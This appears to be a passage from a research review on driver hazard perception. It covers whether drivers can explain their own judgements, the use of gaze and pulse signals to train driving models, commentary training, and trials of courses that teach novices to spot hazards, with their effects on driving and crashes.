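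Interviewing experts this way is slow. Klein and colleagues' interviews generally lasted two hours, and coding each incident took another three to seven, so a thousand incidents would take 5,000 to 9,000 hours. Larger projects are possible. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues had 102 anaesthesiologists work through simulated emergencies and interviewed them after each one. Even so, people collecting driving data would have to choose a few moments to ask about.

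### Can people say why they acted?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust such answers. The best-known sceptics, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices.

One of their examples is a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to fasten a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that his hint had helped. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord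 had played any part.

In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by thinking of a plausible cause. The explanation is right when the real cause is plausible. This makes drivers' explanations hard to check. A child behind a van is a plausible reason for slowing down, so a driver might give it even if they slowed because the road narrowed.

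Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for. People can report what they were paying attention to, especially if they do so at the time or soon afterwards. Reports go wrong when people have to infer an answer about something they never attended to, which often happens when researchers ask about general methods or motives. By this account, "What were you looking at when you eased off?" is a better question than "Why do you slow down for vans?"

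Ericsson and Simon add that as people repeat a task, it becomes automatic and they stop being aware of the intermediate steps. The most practised drivers may therefore be able to report the least. The two sides hardly differ here, since neither would expect a driver to remember rejecting an option that never came to mind.

Recent evidence is more favourable to introspection, at least for deliberate choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine ways, such as size or kitchen quality for homes. They estimated from the choices how much weight each person gave each feature, then compared these estimates with the weights the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where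 1 is perfect agreement. Other people who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less well, so the choosers probably weren't just inferring them from their own behaviour.

People were less accurate at reporting how they had combined the features into a decision. Only 35% to 47% identified their whole method correctly, though about 17% would have done so by guessing. Participants also had advantages that drivers lack. Morris and colleagues showed them both options on a screen with the features listed, and told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. A driver passing a van sees only one street and has to think of the alternatives unaided.

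Drivers would rely less on memory if they reported during the drive, but Helman (2008), in *Situational judgement in driver training and assessment*, found evidence that giving a commentary at the wheel worsens the driving of even skilled police drivers. Helman suggests that drivers comment afterwards or while someone else drives.

### Eye movements and sweat

Drivers can show signs of perceiving danger without describing it. Cameras can record where they look, and electrodes can measure skin conductance, which rises when sweat glands become more active. Tagliabue and colleagues describe an experiment in which police drivers, novices, and drivers who matched the police in age and driving experience watched clips of hazardous driving filmed from a police vehicle. Both experienced groups scanned the road more widely than the novices and looked at each point more briefly. But only the police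 had more frequent skin responses, which the experimenters took as a sign of greater sensitivity to hazards.

This suggests that skin responses can reveal differences between experts that eye movements do not. But the clips showed police driving, so the police may have responded more because the scenes reminded them of their work. In another experiment that Tagliabue and colleagues describe, ordinary experienced drivers responded to a larger share of hazards than novices and learners.

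To help a learner avoid danger, the skin response should come before the danger is obvious. Tagliabue and colleagues consider the earlier evidence on this unclear, so they tested whether practice makes the response start sooner. Sixteen students with little road experience rode a moped simulator through 39 hazardous scenes, then repeated them a week later. The second time, they had fewer accidents and their skin responses began earlier. But they may have remembered where the hazards were, and the experiment did not test them on new ones.

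### Training a car on a driver's pulse

*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) turned a bodily response into a training signal. When people are startled or anxious, less blood flows to their fingers and the pulse there weakens. This can happen as soon as a person senses danger, even if no accident follows, so the signal might capture some avoided dangers that are missing from a record of actions.

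Four experienced drivers each spent about 20 minutes steering a simulated car through a maze while a sensor on one finger measured their pulse. McDuff and Kapoor trained a neural network to predict the strength of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view through the windscreen. It predicted a weaker pulse in tight turns and close to walls. They then used the network's output as part of the reward for a reinforcement learner:

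$$\hat r = w\,r + (1-w)\,\tilde r$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, such as the car's speed, $\tilde r$ is the predicted pulse, and $w$ sets the balance between them. Suppose $w$ is 0.25 and both rewards run from 0 to 1. Driving fast beside a wall might earn 0.8 for speed but only 0.2 for the pulse, for a total of 0.35. Driving more slowly in the open might earn 0.5 and 0.9, for a total of 0.8.

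McDuff and Kapoor tested the learner on keeping up speed, travelling far from the start and reaching a goal. In all three tasks, it improved faster and became cautious about collisions sooner with a suitable mix of the task reward and the predicted pulse than with the task reward alone. When the pulse was weighted too heavily, the car barely moved. In the speed task, the predicted pulse also worked better than a reward for keeping away from walls, so the network had probably learned more than distance. McDuff and Kapoor suggest that the predicted pulse also reflected dangers such as turning too fast.

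The experiment was small, and the main results came from a network trained on one driver's data, though data from the other drivers gave similar results. The learner also had to crash repeatedly in simulation, because the predicted pulse only supplemented a penalty for collisions. A weak pulse doesn't show what alarmed the driver or which action would be dangerous. When the driver is beside a van, it might reflect fear of a hidden child or irritation with the car behind.

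### Training on where the expert looked

Gaze is more specific, because it picks out a place in the scene. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) use it to reduce causal confusion. They recorded people's eye movements during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. For each frame, they made a map that is brightest where the person was looking and has fainter spots where the person looked shortly before and after. The later glances help because people often look towards things that are about to matter.

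The learner then trains on the usual behaviour-cloning loss plus a second term:

$$L = L_{BC} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert m_i - g_i\rVert^2$$

The gaze map for frame $i$ is $g_i$, and $m_i$ is a map of how active the learner's image-processing network is in each part of the picture. There are $N$ frames, and each map has $M$ points. The extra term is large when the network is active where the expert did not look, or inactive where the expert did. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this term matters compared with copying actions. The learner needs gaze data only during training.

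GABRIL's improvement over plain behaviour cloning was 76% larger than the next best method's in the driving simulator and 179% larger in the Atari games.

With a parked van, this approach could record something that a log of actions lacks. If the driver glances at the road just in front of the van, where a child would appear, the gaze map marks that empty patch of road as important. But the map would be the same if the driver were only judging whether there was room to pass, and it doesn't show what might happen at 30 mph. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also acknowledge that irrelevant things can distract even experts.

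Researchers often have people demonstrate tasks through devices that imitate a robot's body or its view of the scene. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) shows that the choice of device changes where people look and therefore how well gaze-based imitation learning works.

A more recent driving model, *FocusDrive* (2026), learns to predict recorded gaze, but for planning it also uses notes on what a driver should focus on. Software screens driving scenes for risks, and people review the results. The model learns to describe an object, point to it in the image and then reason about how to drive. Because the notes don't depend on where a particular driver looked, they could include a van that the driver ignored, if the software or the reviewers notice it.

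## Does hearing or giving a commentary improve hazard perception?

In commentary training, drivers talk through a drive aloud or listen to an expert do so. Instructors often have police and other emergency drivers give a commentary, and New Zealand requires new drivers to give one in the test for a full licence. In most experiments, people do better on hazard perception tests straight after the training. It is much less certain that the benefit lasts, or that it exceeds that of practising without a commentary. Talking while watching for hazards can also make people slower to respond.

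### What a commentary adds to a recording

Young, Crundall and Chapman (2017), in *Commentary driver training*, list four things that a commentary covers: what the driver is doing, what they can see, what might happen and what they intend to do. A commentary on the parked van might be: "Van on the left. I can't see the pavement behind it, so a child could run out. I'm easing off and moving towards the middle." This gives the cue and the event the driver had in mind, neither of which is in the car's log. It doesn't mention the option of holding 30 mph or explain why slowing by 6 mph was enough.

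Real commentaries vary in how much they explain. *Proactive Listening to a Training Commentary improves Hazard Prediction* (Castro, Ventsislavova and colleagues, 2016) quotes an instructor from an Australian study who mostly says where to look, such as "Looking over the crest of the hill" and "Checking amongst the trees". The paper's own commentary, made for drivers in Spain, explains more. In one clip, a red car is trying to join the motorway, and the voice warns that it may be impossible to make room for it because another vehicle is coming up fast behind. The listener hears which option was rejected and why, while a log of the same drive would record only that the car stayed in its lane.

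Learners who hear a commentary receive the expert's cues and predictions, while those who give one have to find the hazards unaided and may never learn which ones they missed.

### Gains straight after training

Crundall, Andrews and colleagues (2010), in *Commentary training improves responsiveness to hazards in a driving simulator*, had learner drivers complete a virtual route with nine hazards, then trained one group in commentary driving and compared its later driving with a control group's. The trained learners had fewer crashes, and they slowed and braked sooner when approaching hazards. The untrained learners drove as though the hazards had surprised them. Training helped more with some types of hazard than others. These results are especially relevant because the learners had to drive rather than just press a button, and because slowing early is what the driver did beside the van.

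Isler and colleagues gave their trainees no expert to copy. Eight young drivers watched 12 clips and talked about any hazards they noticed, including ones that had not yet developed, and how they would respond. Eight others watched the same clips without speaking, and another eight watched muted television commercials. The two untrained groups did not differ significantly on any measure, so Isler and colleagues combined them. Eight experienced drivers also did the training. The table shows the share of hazards each group found on a test before the training and on a test with different clips afterwards.

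| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Young drivers who gave a commentary | 73.1% | 77.2% |
| Young drivers with no training | 76.3% | 62.5% |
| Experienced drivers who gave a commentary | 87.5% | 75.0% |

The trained young drivers caught up with the experienced drivers mainly because the experienced drivers' score fell. Isler and colleagues conclude that the second test was harder, which would also explain why the untrained young drivers' score fell. If so, the training raised the young drivers' score about 18 percentage points above what it would have been without training. But the experienced drivers had the same training, and their score fell nearly as much as that of the untrained young drivers, so the training may not have helped them. The study had no untrained group of experienced drivers for comparison.

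The training's effect on response time is unclear because Isler and colleagues give two averages for the trained young drivers on the second test, 7.66 seconds in one comparison and 6.83 seconds in another. The untrained drivers averaged 7.65 seconds, so the training either shortened responses by about 0.8 seconds or made almost no difference.

*The effects of road commentary training on novice drivers' visual search behaviour* (Cantwell, Isler and Starkey, 2013) used a similar method with 20 learner drivers, most of them 16 or 17 years old. Ten heard an expert's commentary on two practice clips and then gave their own on 12 clips, while the other ten only watched. The trained learners then found 84.9% of hazards, compared with 63.9% for the others. An eye tracker showed that they also concentrated their gaze on more separate areas of the scene, many of them places where a hazard could emerge,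 such as parked cars near schools.

Listening to an expert's commentary can be enough to improve hazard prediction. Castro and colleagues gave 121 drivers a hazard prediction test with 16 clips, each worth up to six points. About half of the drivers then spent eight minutes watching the full clips with an expert's commentary, while the rest had a break. On a second set of clips, the trained drivers' average rose from 2.19 to 3.05 points, and the untrained drivers' from 2.3 to 2.6.

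The commentary may not account for all of the extra half-point, because the trained drivers also saw how each clip ended and so learned whether their predictions had been right. Training added about 0.6 points for hazards that developed gradually and 0.5 for those that appeared abruptly, and the statistical test showed no sign of a difference. These results give little support to Castro and colleagues' suggestion that training matters most for abrupt hazards, which they make because untrained drivers improved with practice only on gradual ones.

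Learners, who most needed help, benefited least from the training. They improved from 1.8 to 2.3, while novices improved from 2.2 to 3.0 and experienced drivers from 2.3 to 3.3. Castro and colleagues think a commentary is easier to learn from if the listener already has experience to connect it to.

### Sharper perception or a lower threshold?

These gains could come from a better ability to tell scenes apart or from a lower threshold for calling a scene hazardous. Isler and colleagues report that Wallis and Horswill found evidence that commentary training lowered this threshold in young drivers.

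In the earlier signal-detection example, one novice waits for more danger than the experienced driver does before pressing. Lowering that novice's threshold to the experienced driver's level would raise presses for dangerous clips from 50% to 84%, but it would also raise presses for harmless ones from 2% to 16%. A test that scored only responses to real hazards would show the improvement but not the extra false alarms.

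A lower threshold for slowing down may still be useful on the road, even though most parked vans have nobody behind them and the driver will usually slow for nothing. But if commentary mainly changes this threshold, novices who look in the wrong place may still miss the van.

### Which parts of the training help?

The best comparison of different exercises is Wetton, Hill and Horswill (2013), *Are what happens next exercises and self generated commentaries useful additions*. They divided 233 novice drivers into a placebo group and four video training groups. The first training group heard an expert's commentary, and the second heard the expert and also gave their own commentaries. The third practised predicting what would happen next when a clip stopped, and the fourth did all of these exercises. The researchers measured everyone's response times before the training, straight afterwards and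 a week later.

All four kinds of training beat the placebo immediately afterwards. The full package produced the largest gain and the prediction exercise the smallest. Expert commentary was significantly better than the prediction exercise on the day and a week later. Adding the trainee's own commentary to the expert's made no significant difference, but Young and colleagues point out that trainees gave their commentaries silently, so nobody could check whether they did it properly.

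The gains shrank significantly within a week, and only the full package still had a significant effect. Isler and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from Chapman, Underwood and Roberts, who combined commentary with training in anticipation and visual search. Some of the changes in young drivers' eye movements were still measurable three to six months later, at least in the laboratory. Because the training combined all three, we can't tell how much the commentary contributed.

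### Talking while watching for hazards

Advanced drivers typically give their commentary at the wheel, but the studies that found benefits had not tested people while they were speaking. *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses* (Young, Chapman and Crundall, 2014) reports two video experiments that did. In one, people who gave a live commentary responded to hazards significantly later than untrained people who stayed silent. In the other, Young and colleagues also tried a shorter, clipped style of commentary to make the task easier, but both styles reduced accuracy and slowed responses compared with silence.

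The speakers first looked at the hazards as early as the silent group did, so something after that first look must have delayed them. But the speakers in the first experiment had also heard an expert's commentary beforehand, and the silent group had not. The 2017 experiment separated the effects of hearing a commentary from those of giving one.

All participants first watched a 30-minute film of a drive. Half heard an experienced commentary driver describe it, and half watched with the sound off. Everyone then took three short hazard perception tests, each with ten hazards and about seven minutes of footage. Half of each group gave a commentary during the first two tests. These are the four groups, with the number of people whose responses Young and colleagues analysed.

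| Film | Tests 1 and 2 | Test 3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| With commentary | Silent | Silent | 11 |
| With commentary | Speaking | Silent | 9 |
| Sound off | Silent | Silent | 12 |
| Sound off | Speaking | Silent | 12 |

Young and colleagues asked everyone to press a key whenever they saw a hazard in the film, and told those who watched with the sound off, and so heard no commentary, that the film was their training in safe driving. They wanted to give both groups equal practice and similar expectations. This seems to have worked, since the two groups' key presses and eye movements during the film did not differ significantly.

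The next table shows how people who had heard the commentary compared with people who had not.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the silent groups | Higher | No difference | No difference |
| Speed of the silent groups | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Accuracy of the speaking groups | Lower | Lower | No difference |
| Speed of the speaking groups | Slower | Slower | No difference |

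"No difference" here means no statistically significant difference. Hearing the expert helped silent viewers find more hazards, but only on the first test, and it never made them respond faster. Among participants who gave a commentary, those who had heard the expert found fewer hazards and took about 0.4 seconds longer to respond than those who had not. A car at 30 mph travels about 5 metres in that time. Young and colleagues counted a missed hazard as the slowest possible response, so the delay reflects missed hazards as well as late presses. Practising for a whole test did not reduce the delay.

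Speaking without having heard the expert caused no such delay. These speakers had only brief instructions to say what they saw, what might happen and what they would do. Young and colleagues suspect that they mostly described the scene, while those imitating the expert tried to predict what other people would do. Both speaking groups rested their eyes on each point more briefly, which suggests that they talked about equally often. If so, the effort of predicting, rather than the amount of talking, would explain the delay. Young and colleagues did not analyse what people said, so this remains a guess.

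By the third test, when everyone was silent, the groups were equally fast and accurate. The people who had spoken earlier looked at hazards sooner than those who had been silent throughout but did not respond sooner, and Young and colleagues could not easily explain the difference. Hearing the commentary did not affect when or for how long people looked at hazards. It led them to scan more widely up and down the scene, but novices also do this more than experienced drivers, so it is not clearly an improvement.

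### Were the earlier control groups paying attention?

Young and colleagues argue that the benefits attributed to commentary in earlier experiments may have come from paying attention. In most of those experiments, the control group watched the training film in silence, without a task. The trainees were searching for hazards, either because the expert kept pointing them out or because the trainees had to talk about them. They also knew they were being trained. Either difference could improve their test scores even if the content of the commentary taught them nothing.

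The results from Isler and colleagues' control groups fit this argument. Young drivers who silently watched 12 driving clips did no better afterwards than those who watched television commercials, so passive viewing may teach very little. But each group had only eight people, so the study could have detected only a very large difference.

Meir, Borowsky and Oron-Gilad tested active search more directly in an experiment that Castro and colleagues and Young and colleagues both describe. Some young drivers practised pressing a button when they saw a hazard, some took a tutorial about hazards, and some did shorter versions of both. A week later, the tutorial group performed worst, and the combined group did not perform significantly better than the group that only practised pressing the button.

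Wetton and colleagues' results fit less well with the idea that any active exercise is enough. Predicting what happens next is an active task, yet listening to an expert helped more. The two exercises may have differed in other ways, such as how many hazards people saw, but the experiment was about five times the size of Young and colleagues'. Its results suggest that an expert's account can help in a way that practice alone does not, at least for a short time.

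The main weakness of the 2017 experiment is its small sample. For the third test, Young and colleagues compared all 20 people who had heard the commentary with all 24 who had not. The difference was almost zero, at 0.06 standard deviations. But with so few people, a 95% confidence interval extends more than half a standard deviation in either direction, so a modest lasting benefit is still possible.

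Young and colleagues calculate that they had an 83% chance of detecting a large benefit of 0.8 standard deviations. That figure fits a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. With the usual two-sided test, the chance is about 73% for that benefit and a little over a third for a benefit of 0.5 standard deviations. A study would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller benefit.

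They expected a large effect because earlier experiments had found one. In a study of drivers with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, Poulsen and others found a benefit of 1.54 standard deviations with ten people in each group. Young and colleagues calculate 1.04 for the experiment by Isler and colleagues, which matches the faster of the two response times reported there. These numbers are large partly because the samples were small. With ten people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so any significant result will look large even if the true effect is moderate.

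The third test also compares commentary with practice, because by then everyone had searched for hazards through a 30-minute film and two tests. People who had not heard the expert may have caught up by practising. If so, commentary would be a quicker way to reach the same level, which could still be useful to an instructor with only half an hour. Young and colleagues add that learners might benefit more than their participants, who had all held a licence for at least a year. The evidence on this is mixed. Learners gained clearly in the experiments by Crundall and colleagues and Cantwell and colleagues, but gained least in the one by Castro and colleagues.

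### The average across 57 papers

*The efficacy of hazard perception training and education* (Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 57 papers, 42 of them about drivers. It included commentary along with other kinds of hazard training. The average benefit for drivers was 0.78 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average trained driver does better than about 78% of untrained drivers.

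Results varied considerably around the average, depending on which part of hazard perception the researchers measured, whether the training was active, passive or mixed, and whether it took one session or several. Active training improved hazard perception more consistently, which fits the argument that engagement matters. Single sessions also gave more consistent gains than multiple sessions. This is surprising if people learn more with more training, but the studies may have differed in other ways too.

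This makes it hard to dismiss hazard training as a whole, but the average does not isolate the effect of commentary. The objection about passive control groups also still applies, because averaging studies that share a flaw would not remove it. Prabhakharan and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how long the improvement lasts and whether it carries over to real driving.

Newer trials have mostly looked at hazard training in general. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) describes a large study that followed teenagers from the start of driver education, in which the trained group outperformed the control group on a hazard perception test. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* sets out a plan to assign 999 learners in Pennsylvania to professional lessons on the road, online hazard training or an online course about vehicle and driver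 safety. The safety course is for the control group and includes no practice at finding hazards. *HazAPP* (O'Neal, Mucciolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a programme that helps parents teach learners to anticipate hazards. The last two publications are study plans and contain no results on whether the training works.

### A truck with nobody behind it

Because hazard perception tests mostly score responses to hazards that develop, these results are only indirect evidence about dangers that never materialise.

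Kahana-Levy, Shavitzky-Golkin and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating hazard awareness skills among drivers regardless of age and experience*, tested whether people could learn about such hazards by watching the same clips several times without explanation. They mixed the clips with uneventful ones and asked viewers to press a button when they noticed a hazard. In one clip, a parked truck could have hidden a pedestrian, but nobody appeared. In another, a pedestrian came out from behind a parked bus. The table shows how many people responded at each viewing.

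| Clip | Viewers | First viewing | Second viewing | Third viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, nobody appears | 16 novices | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| | 21 experienced drivers | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Bus, pedestrian appears | 16 novices | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| | 21 experienced drivers | 20 | 20 | 19 |

Fewer than half of the novices responded to the truck, and watching the clip again made no difference. Eight or nine of the 21 experienced drivers also did not respond. There was only one clip of each kind, so the result may depend on that particular truck. But we would expect the same result if an uneventful scene gives viewers no reason to change their minds about it.

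A commentary could supply that reason by mentioning the pedestrian who might be there. Kahana-Levy and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that asking people to describe what they perceive during the task may interfere with learning. The nearest evidence comes from Cantwell and colleagues, whose trained learners looked more at places such as parked cars near schools. This doesn't show whether they would have slowed down with nobody in sight.

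The evidence therefore supports having an expert name dangers while a novice watches in silence, to improve the novice's hazard perception for a short time. It provides less support for having novices name dangers themselves while also trying to respond to them. Researchers don't yet know how much the words themselves teach. They could find out by giving two groups the same film and the same task of searching for hazards, with one group hearing only descriptions of what is visible and the other also hearing what might happen. They would then need to test both groups on scenes in which nothing happens, like the one with the truck.

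## Does teaching drivers about hazards change how they drive and crash?

People take driving lessons partly to learn how to avoid crashes, but they almost never experience one while learning. Horswill, Hill and colleagues (2022) point this out in *An online hazard perception training course reduces heavy braking, speeding, and over-revving*, and propose showing new drivers videos of other people's crashes. Training like this can change how new drivers behave on real roads for at least two months. There is much less evidence that it prevents crashes, and the one large trial that reported a reduction in crashes found it only among men.

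### Watching other people's crashes

The six-week online course by Horswill and colleagues includes over a hundred clips of real crashes, which show how easily a collision can develop from ordinary driving and how often a driver could have avoided it by anticipating it. Trainees also give commentaries on traffic clips and predict what will happen next, then compare their answers with an expert's.

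A crash clip shows the viewer what happens when the danger materialises, which the log of the parked van does not. But it can't show how often that happens, since somebody chose the clip because it ended in a crash.

Earlier studies had found that the course improved hazard perception on computer tests. Horswill and colleagues ran a randomised trial to find out whether it also changed everyday driving. The participants were novice drivers whose cars had GPS trackers and dashcams triggered by sudden forces. The researchers recorded a month of normal driving, had half the drivers complete the course, and then recorded two more months. The trained drivers significantly reduced their rates of heavy braking, speeding and over-revving.

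The fall in heavy braking is what we would expect if the trained drivers were noticing hazards earlier. Driving more slowly also leaves more time to respond. Over-revving has little to do with spotting hazards, so the course may have made people drive more gently in general. All the drivers knew they were being recorded, so recording alone can't explain the difference between the groups. But those who had just finished a safety course may have felt more pressure to drive well. The three measures don't include crashes, which are too rare to show much in a small group of drivers over two months.

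### How long the skill lasts

Horswill's team designed their course to slow the forgetting that Wetton and others had found a week after shorter training. The course has six half-hour sessions at least a week apart, mixes different kinds of exercise within each session, and contains many more exercises than the earlier training.

*Further down the road* (Horswill, Hill and colleagues, 2023) tested the result in another randomised trial, giving drivers a hazard prediction test about nine days after the course and again after about ten weeks. The trained group did substantially better than the untrained group both times, and its scores did not fall significantly in between. Training also didn't make drivers more confident in their own skill. This matters because some earlier driving courses were followed by more crashes, possibly because drivers who felt more skilled took more risks.

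The trial compared the full course with no course, so it doesn't show which feature made the skill last. Other programmes have had mixed results. Horswill and colleagues describe one that changed where novices looked on the road for about eight months, and two others for which a study found no overall effect in a simulator after six weeks. Chapman and others could still measure changes in eye movements in the laboratory months later, but the changes were no longer significant on the road.

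### Eight minutes of training and a year of crashes

Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT) teaches novice drivers to look at places that could hide a danger. It shows a series of photographs taken from the driver's seat, and the trainee clicks wherever they would look. In one scenario, cars in the left lane hide part of a pedestrian crossing, and the trainee should click the area in front of the first car. If the trainee misses this area twice, the program circles it and explains the danger.

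This kind of training changes where people look. Samuel, Zafian and colleagues report in *Can Young Drivers Learn to Anticipate Hidden Hazards* that novices who had taken RAPT anticipated 62% of hazards on real roads up to a year later, compared with 38% for untrained novices and 82% for experienced drivers. Samuel and colleagues also tested a similar program, Road Aware, on 24 young drivers in a simulator and gave another 24 placebo training. In five new scenarios where the danger never materialised, the Road Aware group looked in the right place 80% of the time, compared with 46% for the placebo group.

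Novices can therefore learn to check places where nothing happens, which watching the truck clip repeatedly had not taught. The insurer State Farm, which developed Road Aware, paid for the study. The study measured only where drivers looked, and a driver can glance at the gap in front of a van without slowing down.

Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, tested whether RAPT reduces crashes. They recruited 5,251 people aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their driving test at one of six licensing offices in California. The offices alternated weekly between giving new drivers the full program and giving them only its opening test. The training took about eight minutes. Thomas and colleagues then checked state crash records for the following year.

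| Group | Crashes without training | Crashes with RAPT | Rate per 100 drivers without training | Rate per 100 drivers with RAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 139 | 107 | 10.6 | 8.1 |
| Women | 87 | 106 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Everyone | 226 | 213 | 8.9 | 8.2 |

In a statistical model, crash rates did not differ significantly between trained and untrained drivers overall. Trained men had a crash rate 23.7% lower than untrained men (95% confidence interval about 5% to 42% lower). Trained women had a rate about 11% higher than untrained women, but the interval runs from about 16% lower to 46% higher, so the training may have lowered their crash rate, raised it or had no effect.

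Several findings call for caution about the result for men. Thomas and colleagues compared five statistical models, and the evidence that RAPT affected men and women differently was borderline, with a p-value of 0.047 in the model they chose and 0.058 in a more detailed one. RAPT also had no significant effect on how soon drivers had their first crash. Among 16-year-old men, the trained group had slightly more crashes than the untrained group, so the whole reduction came from those aged 17 and 18.

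It is also unclear how the training would have worked. On average, trainees identified 2.0 of the nine hazards before the training and 6.8 afterwards, but those who improved most did not have fewer crashes. Thomas and colleagues suggest that men had more room to improve because they crash more, or that men learn better from computer programs, but they didn't test either explanation.

The US road safety agency NHTSA, which commissioned the trial, began a replication in 2017 that gives the comparison group placebo training of similar length. NHTSA's project record, *Hazard Perception and Distracted Driving Training Intervention for Teens*, describes the trial's effect on men as unexpectedly large. It lists the replication as active, with no results, although the planned end date was December 2024. In a later research plan, *Factors That Influence Effectiveness of Hazard Anticipation and Attention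 Maintenance Training*, NHTSA says that only one hazard anticipation programme for novices has been shown to reduce crashes, and cites the original trial.

### A course that few people took

A British trial found no effect on crashes, but most people in it never did the training. In *Driver2020*, Helman and Weekley (2024) randomly assigned learners aged 17 to 24 to groups, one of which could take three online modules on hazard perception. Over their first year of driving, 803 people from that group reported 0.041 collisions per 1,000 miles and 948 controls reported 0.045, which was not a significant difference.

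Only 11% of those who received the offer completed even one module. If the same share of the 803 took the course, and it cut their collisions by a quarter, collisions in the whole group would fall by less than 3%, which the trial could not have detected. The trial does show that offering voluntary training is unlikely to make much difference if so few people accept.

People who did at least one module needed an average of 1.19 attempts to pass the theory test, compared with 1.37 for similar people in the control group. They also reported less speeding in their first three months, scoring 11.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 14.3. But people who volunteer for extra safety training may already have been more careful.

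### Crashing in a simulator

*Training for the unexpected* (Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes, 2026) followed learners for longer. It covers 2,372 people who trained on simulators at Dutch driving schools between 2008 and 2023. Some also had about four hours of hazard awareness training. In this training, the simulator first tracked their head movements and corrected them when they failed to look in the right places at intersections. They then drove through scenarios designed to make them crash.

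In one scenario, a truck blocks the view of an intersection. A learner who edges forward to see past it hits an approaching car. The simulator replays the crash and gives feedback on the clue the learner missed and the safer choice, which was to wait until the truck had gone. The learner then tries again. Unlike someone watching a crash clip, the learner sees the consequences of their own choice and of a safer one.

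Kuipers and colleagues compared up to 197 trained learners with up to 521 who had used simulators without this training.

| Measure | Without hazard training | With hazard training |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of lessons on the road | 43.3 | 39.2 |
| Passed the driving exam first time | 52% | 64% |
| Average exam attempts | 1.78 | 1.53 |
| Violations in first year (score from 0 to 20) | 2.05 | 2.06 |
| Errors in first year (score from 0 to 12) | 1.77 | 1.63 |
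| Had an accident in first year | 9% | 10% |
| Had an accident in most recent year | 11% | 9% |

The differences in road lessons and exam results are statistically significant, but none of the differences after licensing are. The trained learners' score for looking in the right places rose from 3.75 to 5.94 out of 10. The other learners' simulators could not measure this, so some of the improvement may have come from ordinary practice at intersections.

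Raftery and Wundersitz conclude in their review for Austroads that hazard training improves hazard perception and may improve driving, but has limited effects on crashes. They warn that it may help people pass hazard perception tests without making them less likely to crash, though this needs further research.

However, the Dutch study doesn't rule out a useful reduction in accidents. The first-year comparison included only 124 trained drivers and 462 others, so the trained drivers' true accident rate could be anywhere from about 5 percentage points lower than the others' to 7 points higher. Researchers would need roughly 2,500 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 24% fall from a rate of 9%. The result for violations is more informative, because it makes a reduction of more than about a fifth unlikely.

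Kuipers and colleagues did not randomly assign learners to groups. Learners received the training if their school's simulator had the right equipment, and the crash scenarios weren't available before 2013, so the groups may differ in school and year as well as training. Drivers reported their own accidents, violations and lessons, sometimes years later, in a questionnaire that nobody had independently validated. Kuipers works for Green Dino, which makes the simulators and the training, and sits on its board. The company also supplied the data and helped pay for the study. These ties are more of a reason to doubt the good exam results than the lack of effect on accidents, since the company would not benefit from that finding.

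### Knowing about a danger and leaving room for it

Kuipers and colleagues explain their results using a distinction from earlier work by Willem Vlakveld. Hazard awareness is the conscious skill of finding a particular danger, such as a child who could be hidden behind a van, and deciding how to respond. Risk awareness is a general and largely unconscious tendency to keep a safety margin, for example by slowing down and leaving more room, and it depends on emotion and motivation. Kuipers and colleagues argue that training mainly improves hazard awareness, and that risk awareness matters more once nobody is supervising the driver.

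Some of their data fit this account. Across the whole sample, drivers' average error score fell from 1.44 in their first year to 1.15 in their most recent year, while their violation score rose from 1.97 to 2.69. The drivers seem to have become more skilled and less careful. Learners who kept larger margins in the simulator also tended to report fewer violations in their first year on the road, but the correlation was only −0.17, or about 3% of the variation.

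But Green Dino also intended its training to improve risk awareness. The truck scenario teaches learners to keep a larger margin, and the company hoped that virtual crashes would make them more cautious. If their habits didn't change, the training failed at one of its aims. In a simulator test at intersections, trained learners scored 5.46 out of 10 for safety margins and untrained learners scored 5.44, so the training may not have produced any improvement that could fade after the exam.

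The distinction also doesn't explain the other trials very well. The Australian drivers sped less after the crash-clip course, which suggests training can change safety margins, at least for two months. That course was meant to persuade drivers that they could crash and would benefit from better hazard perception, so it may have affected their motivation as well as their skill.

RAPT had no effect on traffic violations, as we would expect from the distinction. NHTSA also cites research suggesting that hazard training works better for young drivers who are less aggressive and less thrill-seeking. But in California only the men seemed to benefit from RAPT, even though women kept larger margins than men in the Dutch simulators. If training only helped people who are already cautious, RAPT should have helped women at least as much as men.

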